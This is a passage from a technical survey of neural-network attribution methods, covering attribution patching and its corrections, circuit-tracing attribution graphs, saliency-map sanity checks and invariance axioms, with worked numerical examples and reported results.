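$S$ is the rate at which the logit changes as the activations move towards the concept. With a gradient of (0.5, −1) and $v$ = (0.8, 0.6), $S$ is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so moving the activations slightly towards the concept lowers the logit.

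Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, find $v$ from examples. For the concept "striped", they collect images of striped textures and some random images, and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to the boundary between the sets. Their method, TCAV, reports the share of images of a class, such as zebras, for which $S$ is positive. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a variant that instead averages $S$ over the class and uses a t-test to compare the result with that for random images.

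TCAV addresses the objection only for concepts the user thinks of in advance. The linear classifier may also detect something else the striped images share, such as a plain background. $S$ measures sensitivity, so it can be zero even for a concept that the prediction depends on.

### Estimating the effect of swapping an activation

To measure contribution, researchers need a difference as well as a derivative. In activation patching, the difference comes from a second prompt. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". The altered version replaces the second "John" with a third name, which leaves Mary and John about equally likely. A researcher runs the model on the original sentence, replaces one component's activation with its value from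 the altered sentence, and recomputes the later layers. The effect is the resulting change in a metric $M$, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

This takes a forward pass for every component, which may be an attention head, a neuron or a connection between two parts. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 connections between its attention heads and feed-forward layers. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all the effects together. If $a$ is the activation on the original prompt and $a'$ the activation on the altered one,

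$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a}.$$

*AtP* (2024) reports that attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass to cover all components. Hanna and colleagues point out that its formula is essentially gradient times input with a baseline. The baseline is an activation that the model computes for another prompt, so researchers don't have to invent a neutral one.

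Attribution patching estimates the result of a specific swap of activations, so anyone can check the estimate by carrying out the swap. Pixel attributions are harder to check this way because researchers disagree about what it means to remove a pixel.

Saturation makes the estimate inaccurate, as it does for gradient times input. If $M(a) = 3\min(a, 1)$, swapping $a = 2$ for $a' = 0$ lowers $M$ from 3 to 0, but the slope at $a = 2$ is 0, so the estimate is 0. In the opposite direction, from 0 to 2, the starting slope is 3 and the estimate is 6, twice the true effect. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found overestimates like this second one. The true effects were typically about half the estimates, and the two were only weakly related ($R^2$ = 0.27). For the most extreme connection, the metric flattened out during the swap.

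Attention can hide an effect in a similar way. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once its score has changed by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. For a weight of 0.01, that change is about 4.6, and the derivative at the starting point gives almost no indication of its effect.

### Better estimates from integration and relevance rules

Hanna and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the problem. Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over $m$ blends of the two prompts' embeddings, $z$ and $z'$:

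$$(a' - a) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')}$$

The method used five steps. It remains fast because each blended run yields gradients for every connection. It also works when $M$ measures how far the output distribution has moved from the original. Plain attribution patching can't use that metric, because the metric's gradient is zero at the original prompt.

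Because this blending changes all the other activations along with the one being swapped, taking more steps need not bring EAP-IG's estimate closer to the true effect of the swap. The estimate would converge to that effect if a researcher moved only the one activation from $a$ to $a'$ and integrated along the way. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) takes the gradients at the midpoints of the steps, which reduces the integration error without extra computation but doesn't remove the error caused by changing the other activations.

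The mismatch may explain the mixed results. On six tasks with GPT-2 Small, the correlation between EAP-IG and true patching was always above 0.8 and higher than for the plain estimate. But the total error was not consistently lower, and EAP-IG ranked the full set of connections less accurately, though it did better among the few dozen most important ones.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the difference $a' - a$ and replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. At an activation function, the coefficient is the ratio of output to input instead of the slope. In the saturated example, the ratio is 3/2. The next table adds a second case, with $a' = 0.5$. The integrals in the table follow the path of the single activation.

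| Method | Swap from 2 to 0 | Swap from 2 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | −3 | −1.5 |
| Attribution patching | 0 | 0 |
| Integration along the path | −3 | −1.5 |
| Relevance rule | −3 | −2.25 |

The relevance rule is exact in the first case only because both the altered activation and the function's value there are zero. Still, it needs no more passes than attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both with true patching on 100 pairs of sentences about two people, one of whom gives the other something. These are some of the correlations:

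| Model | Attention, attribution patching | Attention, RelP | Feed-forward, attribution patching | Feed-forward, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.471 | 0.622 |

The increase from 0.006 to 0.956 highlighted in the abstract is the largest in the study. On Qwen2 7B, the largest model, even RelP's estimates agree only moderately with the effects measured by intervention. Correlation also ignores scale, so estimates that were all exactly twice the measured effects would still score 1.

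### Checking the estimates against real swaps

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measures the error of attribution patching on the five attention heads with the largest true effects. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. The leading part of the error is $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. One extra backward pass computes this term, and its size relative to the original estimate serves as a warning score.

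Adding this term cut the error on Llama 3.1 8B from 19.8% to 8.4% for a task with two names, and splitting the swap into five steps cut it to 3.5%. In the saturated example, a single correction has no effect because the slope and curvature are both zero at 2. Five steps give −2.4 because the last two steps start on the sloping part.

The correction helped little with recalling facts. On Gemma 2 2B, the error fell from 51.7% to 40.7% with five corrected steps, and to 40.6% with ten-step integrated gradients. Since the two approximations reach nearly the same error, they have probably both converged, or else both miss the same steep stretch. If they have converged, the remaining error comes from a mismatch between the quantity they integrate and the one the swap measures, and more steps won't remove it.

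*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses real swaps to correct the estimates. Many of the errors on a single prompt have the same sign, so the method carries out the swap for a small sample of components, takes the median error, and shifts all the unchecked estimates by that amount. On Gemma 2 9B, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when the same amount of computation was used to check only the largest estimates.

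Attribution patching needs some checking against true patching on every new model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between the two in one robot-control model (0.089). For changes to direction words, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any type of change, but the real effect was negative.

Even perfect estimates of single swaps may not identify the whole mechanism, because single swaps can miss components that substitute for each other. Hanna and colleagues used the scores to select a circuit, a small set of connections that should preserve the model's behaviour when all the others carry activations from the altered prompt. On the task with Mary and John, circuits from true patching preserved over 80% of the behaviour, while those from both gradient methods levelled off at about 60%. But on a task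 about naming categories, such as gems for diamonds, a version of EAP-IG found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 connections, and true patching did not.

### Attribution graphs

An important attention head or neuron may still be hard to interpret, since many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train a second network to re-express activations as features that each ideally stand for one concept, with only a few active at a time. In one small model that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues studied, about 100 features accounted for most of its ability to match verbs to subjects, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half.

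In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, published Anthropic's method for connecting features into an attribution graph:

1. Train a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers. Each feature reads from one layer and can add to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.
2. Run the original model on a prompt. Hold the attention weights and normalizing divisors at the values they take there, and add constant error terms for whatever the substitute gets wrong.
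3. For each pair of active features, compute the attribution $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$. Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the derivative of the target feature's input with respect to it.
4. Keep the features and links with the most influence on the output, and group similar features by hand.

The third step is gradient times input again. Because the method has fixed or replaced everything nonlinear between two features, the attributions into a feature add up to its input, and saturation can't distort them. But they are exact only for the substitute model on this prompt. The original model may work differently, so the researchers treat the attributions as hypotheses about it and test them by changing its features.

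For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size. When the researchers reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit did not change, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, although by the same logic it should have answered 92.

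Some of these tests are almost bound to succeed, because the interventions also hold attention fixed, so a feature's direct effect on the next one follows from the same weights that produced the link. The tests are more informative when they check whether the effect carries on to later features and the output. Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. When the researchers disturbed the substitute and the original model in the same way, the resulting changes were similar one layer later (a cosine of about 0.8) but diverged more over further layers.

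Developers can apply the method to other models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for popular models with public weights. *CLT-Forge* (2026) trained a substitute for the version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights in 17 hours on eight GPUs.

### What the substitute leaves unexplained

The substitute reproduces the original model's output exactly only because its error terms make up any difference. Without them, and with attention free to change, the largest substitute for Anthropic's 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The error terms are unexplained. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so they could not find where the refusal came from.

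A graph computed with fixed attention weights doesn't explain why the model attended to particular words. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the prediction "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" preceded it. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question, the graph omits the step that identified the right answer. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention weights through interactions between features and adds these interactions to the graphs.

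The graphs also show only active features by default. Claude has features that represent being unable to answer, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why Claude answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know to look for these inactive features.

The features may partly reflect how the substitute was trained. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public substitutes of a simpler type, in which each feature writes to only one layer. In late layers, around half of the feature activity came from features that closely matched a single neuron of the original model. Only these features reliably reappeared when the researchers retrained the substitute, and only these matched the derivatives of the layer they replaced. This is a serious problem for attribution because the links in a graph depend on those derivatives. The other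 features captured specific concepts that single neurons missed. The selected feature responded to the phrase itself for 75.6% of the two-word phrases tested, while neurons did so for almost none. An accurately labeled feature can therefore still be a poor guide to how the original layer computes its output.

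## Attributions that ignore the model

An attribution method can produce heat maps that hardly depend on the layers that make the decision, which is a worse failure than misjudging how much a pixel or feature contributed. This failure is easy to miss by eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared heat maps from several attribution methods with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses neither a network nor training data. The edge detector's picture of a bird looked much like the heat maps. The paper proposed two tests that an edge detector would fail.

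### Randomizing the weights and the labels

The weight test is the one that Hanawa and colleagues later applied to retrieved training examples. For heat maps it goes as follows:

1. Compute the heat map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the last layer's weights with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain.
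4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

In the label test, researchers shuffle the training labels, train a second network until it has memorized more than 95% of them, and compare its heat maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If the labels were diagnoses of CT scans and both networks produced the same map for a scan, that map could not be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

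Adebayo and colleagues ran both tests on small networks for handwritten digits and clothing images. They also ran the weight test on Inception v3, a large classifier of ImageNet photographs. They compared the maps using four measures:

- the rank correlation of the pixel scores, with their signs;
- the rank correlation of the absolute scores;
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the average, spread and pattern of the scores in small windows;
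- the correlation between the edge directions in the two maps (HOG).

The gradient passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the maps from guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM. In one example, guided backpropagation gave virtually the same map of a child's X-ray whether the network was trained or had random weights.

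The original experiment overstated this failure because of a bug in its code, which Sixt and colleagues confirmed. The bug kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even after the early layers were randomized. With the bug fixed, the maps still don't depend on the last layers, but they do change when the early layers are randomized.

### When the similarity measure decides the result

For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the result depended on the similarity measure. The outline of the bird remained visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights, and similarity was high by SSIM, HOG and the rank correlation of the absolute scores. When the scores kept their signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

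Adebayo and colleagues had reported the high similarity in an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. Sundararajan and Taly's (2018) note on that paper traced the similarity to the analysis taking absolute values and including black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical digit image. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives these pixels a score of zero whatever the network computes, and the shared zeros raise the correlation. If the other 20% of the scores were independent noise, the rank correlation of the absolute scores would still be about 0.98.

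When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4. The remaining correlation comes from the image itself, because integrated gradients multiplies the averaged gradients by the pixel values. Multiplying one digit image by two unrelated random vectors gives two products with a correlation of 0.424.

This is a good defence of the signed scores, but not of the heat maps usually shown, which omit the signs. Someone looking at one could still mistake a random network's map for an explanation. They could detect the mistake from the sum of the scores, which approaches zero as the weights become random, but developers usually rescale a heat map before displaying it, which hides the sum. Sundararajan and Taly agree that the display of attributions needs more work.

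The choice of measure still matters for newer methods. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested the built-in heat map of a small image transformer. After randomization, only 10.9% of the map's top-ranked patches were the same, close to the 10% expected by chance. Yet its cosine similarity to the original was 0.963, which by itself would look like a clear failure. Smooth maps without negative scores have a high cosine similarity even when they highlight different places.

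### How guided backpropagation redraws the image

Guided backpropagation can produce a recognizable image of a cat from a network with random weights, even though the network has learned nothing. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, show how this happens in a network with a single convolutional layer of random filters. A filter is active on a small patch of the image if the dot product of its weights with the patch is positive. Guided backpropagation adds up the active filters that have a positive weight to the chosen class.

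Suppose the patch is (1, 0) and the active filters are (1, 1) and (1, −1). If both filters have weight 1 for the class, the gradient is (2, 0), a multiple of the patch. If the weights are 1 and −1, the gradient is (0, 2), which is perpendicular to the patch. Guided backpropagation drops the filter with the negative weight and gives (1, 1), which is only roughly parallel to the patch. With hundreds of random filters, though, the perpendicular components cancel and the sum points in the patch's direction. The same happens at every patch, so the pieces combine into a copy of the image. Choosing another class selects different filters, but their sum points the same way.

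The gradient of such a network looks like random noise, as it should. DeconvNet also produces noise, because it includes the inactive filters. Adding max-pooling makes DeconvNet behave like guided backpropagation, since the largest activation in a region usually comes from an active filter. Small patches also help, because larger ones need more filters before their sideways parts cancel. A convolutional network with 64 filters produced a clearer picture than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden neurons.

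The theorems assume random weights, so for trained networks Nie and colleagues rely on approximations and experiments. In VGG-16, a classifier with 16 layers of weights, the trained filters drop patches without edges, and higher layers drop more of the background, leaving a clean outline of the object. Signals from different neurons in the first fully connected layer produce nearly the same outline, so it hardly matters which of these neurons the class depends on.

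Across 10,000 photographs, switching the class being explained changed the gradient maps far more than the guided backpropagation or DeconvNet maps. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 labelled it a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the other two maps stayed almost the same, so a developer using them to investigate the error would still have seen a panda in both.

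### Why later layers stop mattering

The z-plus rule of LRP has a different problem, which Sixt and colleagues trace to matrix multiplication. At each layer, the rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose that four layers all have the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

and that the relevance starts at (1, 0) to explain "cat" and at (0, 1) to explain "dog".

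| Layers passed | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |
| 4 | (0.5008, 0.4992) | (0.4992, 0.5008) |

Each layer reduces the difference between the two explanations to a fifth of what it was. The total relevance is still 1, so a developer who checked only conservation would find nothing wrong.

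Sixt and colleagues prove a general version. A long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which has the form $C = c\gamma^\top$ for two fixed vectors $c$ and $\gamma$. For any starting relevance $v$,

$$Cv = (\gamma \cdot v)\, c,$$

so the result always lies along $c$, and $v$ affects only its size and sign. Rescaling the heat map removes the size as well. The theorem requires the matrices to approach a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. In simulations with matrices the size of VGG-16's, the columns all pointed in the same direction, to within rounding error, after seven multiplications.

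The vector $c$ still depends on the image, because the matrices of the z-plus rule contain the activations. The heat maps therefore differ between images and follow the objects in them, which makes the fault hard to notice. Sixt and colleagues add that the standard datasets mostly show one kind of object per image, so few users ask for explanations of two classes in the same image.

Negative entries can keep the explanations different. The matrix with 1.2 on the diagonal and −0.2 elsewhere also preserves the total, but after four layers it gives (2.42, −1.42) for the cat and (−1.42, 2.42) for the dog.

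### Which methods failed, and why DeepLIFT did not

Sixt and colleagues measured the effect in real networks by propagating pairs of random relevance vectors back from a late layer and calculating the cosine between the results. A cosine near 1 means that the map no longer depends on the relevance from later layers. They used 200 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a deeper network whose skip connections carry activations past some of its layers.

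| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| LRP, z-plus rule | converged |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule with α = 2 | converged |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | converged |
| Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet | converged |
| LRP, z-rule | did not converge |
| DeepLIFT | did not converge |

Three less common methods, PatternAttribution, Excitation Backprop and RectGrad, also converged. Raising α to 5 weakened the effect on VGG-16 but made the maps noisy. The z-rule does not converge because it equals gradient times input in these networks, and the gradient's matrices contain negative entries.

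For one photograph, the z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on VGG-16 were almost identical. The SSIM between the map for the correct class and the map for a random class was very close to 1 for the methods that converged and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

DeepLIFT keeps separate totals for positive and negative contributions but lets them mix. When a negative contribution passes through a negative weight, it becomes positive in the layer below. Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing by sending positive contributions only through positive weights and negative ones only through negative weights. This version converged like the other methods. Because the experiment changed only one part of the method, it is strong evidence that mixing keeps DeepLIFT from converging.

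Combining rules, as later guidance for LRP recommends, only partly solves the problem. On VGG-16, using the z-rule in the fully connected layers and an alpha-beta rule below them made the maps respond to the later layers again, but only the brightness of each region changed, not the details within it. On ResNet-50, which has just one fully connected layer, the combination still converged.

### The task can decide the verdict

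Saliency maps for a trained network and a random one can be similar and both be correct. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network should respond to it and a random network probably will too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this confounds the weight test. The task determines both what the network learns and which images researchers use for the comparison, so the maps may be similar because of the task and not the method.

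They designed tasks in which a trained network should attend to something that a random network would not single out:

- Some images contained a digit and a rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape.
- Other images placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only one of the two determined the label.

Guided backpropagation, like the plain gradient, passed the test on these tasks. Its maps highlighted the digit for one network and the shape for the other. Of the two photographs, they highlighted the espresso but not the baboon. When the network had random weights, they highlighted both photographs.

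These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the network, though the evidence consists of example images without similarity scores. They don't show that the method can tell classes apart. In the paired photographs, the baboon is irrelevant to every label, so the network can filter it out in its convolutional layers. Nie and colleagues had already found that guided backpropagation reflects the filtering in those layers. A harder test would use one network that needs each object for a different class, and produce a map for each class. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that randomization may be too weak a test to separate the existing methods.

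A method can also fail the randomization test on one architecture and pass it on another. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) randomized three networks that locate objects in photographs and scored how visibly the maps changed. Guided backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD and 1 on Faster R-CNN. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs for guided backpropagation to modify, so the method returns the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, both the trained and the random network produced a checkerboard pattern, which raised the SSIM between their maps. The scores are rough because they come from visual inspection of 15 detections, but the difference between networks is clear.

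### What random weights leave in place

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the weight test and occlusion tests rank methods very differently. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each photograph with blurred copies and measured how far the network's confidence fell. It fell further with guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP than with the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation does worse than all three on the weight test.

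Part of their explanation concerns noise. For two windows $A$ and $B$ from different maps, SSIM multiplies a factor that compares their means by a second factor,

$$\frac{2\,\text{cov}(A, B) + c}{\text{var}(A) + \text{var}(B) + c},$$

where $c$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the product is close to zero, which is the best possible score on the test. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so the gradient's good score may owe as much to noise as to faithfulness.

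The rest of the explanation is that randomizing from the top down leaves much of the network intact, for three reasons:

- If the trained lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it either. A faithful map should score it at zero before and after randomization.
- Skip connections carry signals past a randomized layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained correlated with their original values, so a faithful map should also stay partly the same.
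- Large activations tend to dominate whatever random weights they meet. For two equally large groups of neurons, one with activations at least ten times those of the other, their theorem puts the chance that the weaker group makes the larger positive contribution to the next neuron at no more than about 3%.

They conclude that researchers should use the test only to check whether randomization changes a method's maps at all, not to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, and it means that moderate similarity after randomization is not evidence against a method.

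But these arguments don't justify maps that are nearly identical for a cat and a dog. Sixt and colleagues obtained those maps from a trained network without randomizing anything, and noise would have made them less similar. The occlusion results don't justify them either, because blurring the edges of the only object in a photograph probably lowers the network's confidence in the right class even if the map would have been the same for any other class.

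### The alignment theory of 2025

Nie and colleagues analyse guided backpropagation and DeconvNet but not LRP, while the rank-one theorem covers the z-plus rule but not guided backpropagation. Zheng and colleagues offer one explanation for both groups of methods, based on how closely a heat map aligns with the input, as measured by the cosine between them. Rules that filter out negative signals keep the weights on the same side as the input and discard those that would cancel them, so the sum points roughly towards the input.

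Their theorem for a single hidden layer needs weaker assumptions than the earlier one. The weights don't have to be Gaussian, as long as they point in every direction equally often. Another theorem explains why the effect builds up over many layers. If the relevance that reaches a layer is proportional to its activations, the map below it will be closer to the input than if the relevance were random. The filtering in each layer therefore makes the filtering in the next more effective. Randomizing the weights in the top layers doesn't disturb this process, so the maps hardly change.

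The further theorem assumes that the neurons' weight vectors are of equal length and at right angles. This is nearly true of VGG-16 with random weights. It is less true after training, when the maps also match the input less closely.

Zheng and colleagues tested their theory against each of the older ones:

- They compared three kinds of random weights on VGG-16. Weights spread evenly around a ring, which are not Gaussian but favour no direction, gave maps as close to the input as Gaussian weights did. Weights drawn from a uniform distribution for each entry, which favour some directions, did worse.
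- They set most weights to zero instead of randomizing them, keeping 0.25% of the inputs in a fully connected layer, for example. The maps then lost much of their content.
- They started the backward pass from only the weakest tenth of the active neurons in a layer. In the higher layers, the maps looked the same as those from the strongest tenth.

The last result is hard to reconcile with the idea that large activations explain the insensitivity. The other two weaken the older theories less than Zheng and colleagues suggest. Nie and colleagues assumed Gaussian weights but didn't claim that their result depended on them, so the ring experiment extends their theory without refuting it. Setting weights to zero can produce columns of zeros or columns at right angles, both of which the rank-one theorem excludes.

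Zheng and colleagues interpret the maps as showing what information the network extracts from the input, not how much each pixel mattered. This interpretation fits the evidence well. It also means the methods are less useful than their users assumed, because a network may extract the outlines of both a cat and a dog, whichever it predicts.

### What a fail and a pass each show

An attribution method fails in a way that matters if the network's output changes but the map does not. A developer can't use such a map to find a fault in the layers that changed or to learn why the network preferred one class. The map may still show what the early layers respond to. Before concluding that a method has failed, it is worth checking that the output did change, and repeating the comparison with signed scores and without the pixels that the baseline forces to zero.

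Partial failures can be informative when reported layer by layer. *FedXCrop* (2026) ran the weight test on a crop-disease classifier, using 40 photographs. When only the final classifier layer was randomized, Grad-CAM's maps had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the originals, while SmoothGrad's had 0.75. SmoothGrad's correlation rose to 0.81 when the last feature block was also randomized, and fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only after the randomization reached earlier blocks. SmoothGrad had pointed to the diseased spots more often than Grad-CAM, but much of that success apparently came from the structure of the image rather than what the classifier had learned.

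Passing the weight test shows only that the weights affect the map. Sarpong and Commey note that a method can pass both the weight and label tests and still tell users nothing useful. Recent work is more careful. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the weight test as one diagnostic among several, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' objections. The latter compares absolute scores, however, which brings back the problem that Sundararajan and Taly identified. For a developer who wants to know why a network chose one class over another, comparing the maps for the two classes on the trained network is a more direct check than either randomization test.

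## Explanations that change when the prediction does not

Explanations can change when the network's output stays the same. Researchers have observed this after adding a constant to all the data, swapping one network for another that computes the same function, and altering an input slightly. Such a change counts against the explanation method only if the network's computation also stayed the same, which is often hard to establish.

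### Adding a constant to the data

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compare two networks that differ only in how they encode the input. They add the same vector $m$ to every input and correct the first layer's biases from $b$ to $b - w \cdot m$. Each neuron in that layer then computes

$$w \cdot (x + m) + b - w \cdot m = w \cdot x + b,$$

so the activations, the output and the gradient are all the same as before. They argue that the explanation should be the same too, a requirement they call input invariance.

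The function $f(x) = 2x$ gives 6 at $x = 3$. If we add 10 to the data, the input becomes 13, and the corrected function, $2x - 20$, still gives 6.

| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 6 | 6 |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 26 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 6 | 26 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline moved from 0 to 10 | 6 | 6 |

Gradient times input now gives the feature a score of 26 for an output of 6. Integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 also gives 26, but this score correctly measures the change in output from the baseline. After the shift, 0 stands for what used to be −10, where the output is −20. Moving the baseline along with the data restores the score of 6. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists the general property as affine scale invariance, which means that if the input and the baseline are shifted or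 stretched together, and the model is adjusted to match, the attributions do not change.

Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on a digit classifier with 98.3% accuracy, using pixel values from 0 to 1 for one network and from −1 to 0 for the other. Gradient times input can't highlight zeros, which are the black background in the first encoding and the white strokes in the second. Its maps changed between the two networks, as did those from LRP's z-rule and from integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. The maps from the plain gradient and guided backpropagation stayed the same. Those from integrated gradients with a black baseline also stayed the same, because that baseline was the lowest pixel value in each encoding. SmoothGrad averages another method's maps, and its results changed only when that method's did.

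The shift can also differ from pixel to pixel. In another experiment, Kindermans and colleagues chose a shift that would make a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input, the z-rule, and integrated gradients with either baseline, although the predictions did not change. Integrated gradients would give the original map again if the shift were also added to the original baseline, because a plain black image no longer corresponds to the old black image.

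Lyu and colleagues accept input invariance as necessary for faithfulness. That seems right for gradient times input, since its scores depend on an arbitrary choice of zero that the user can't adjust. When integrated gradients fails the test, it is mostly because the user forgot to convert the baseline. Passing is weak evidence of faithfulness, because guided backpropagation passes even though its maps hardly depend on a network's last layers.

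### Two networks that compute the same function

Implementation invariance, the axiom that networks with equal outputs on every input should get equal attributions, is more controversial. Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT and LRP violate it, using two small networks:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

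The inner parts differ only when $x_1$ is below 1, and there both networks output 0. At the input (3, 1), both output 1. With a reference of (0, 0), the methods give these scores to $x_1$ and $x_2$:

| Method | $f$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP, z-rule without biases in the denominator | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
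| LRP, z-rule with biases in the denominator | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |

The last row shows that not every version of LRP breaks the axiom here, since the z-rule with biases is just gradient times input.

Sundararajan and colleagues explain the violations by noting that the chain rule holds for derivatives but not in general for finite differences. Along a single chain of neurons, finite differences multiply correctly because the intermediate differences cancel. The problem arises where several inputs meet. In $f$, the network subtracts 1 after combining the inputs, so the flat part of the last ReLU halves both contributions. In $g$, it subtracts 1 from $x_1$ alone, so only that input's contribution shrinks, from 3 to 2.

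Lyu and colleagues reject the axiom as a condition for faithfulness because of their sorting example. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) gives a more detailed example of one function computed in two ways. Two models add numbers modulo $p$, keeping only the remainder after division by $p$. One looks up a separate answer for each pair of numbers, and the other applies a single shared rule. They give the same answers with the same confidence. But changing one stored answer need not affect any other, while changing the rule affects many answers at once. For $p = 5$, the lookup table's predictions can change in 100 independent ways, and the rule's predictions in only 4.

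These counts depend on which changes the researcher allows. For one trained network, the count was 100 when all its weights could vary and 4 when Lžičař considered only changes that the rule permits. Networks with random weights had the same counts. The work therefore supports the survey's point that predictions don't determine the mechanism, but it doesn't show which mechanism a trained network has learned.

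Implementation invariance is therefore a sensible requirement for claims about which inputs account for a function's output, but not for claims about how the network reached that output. But a method that violates the axiom hasn't necessarily detected a difference in reasoning. DeepLIFT gives $f$ and $g$ different scores because they subtract a constant in different places, and few users would call that a different reason for the output.

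Developers rarely have two trained networks that compute exactly the same function. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) compared pairs of classifiers that shared a pretrained language model and differed only in the random starting weights of the layers on top. For inputs that both classified alike, they took the quarter of tokens ranked most important for each classifier and divided the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either set. The average over 16 combinations of model and dataset was 0.68 for simple gradients and 0.56 for integrated gradients. A score of 0.56 means that roughly 72% of the tokens in one top quarter are also in the other, while random rankings would score about 0.14.

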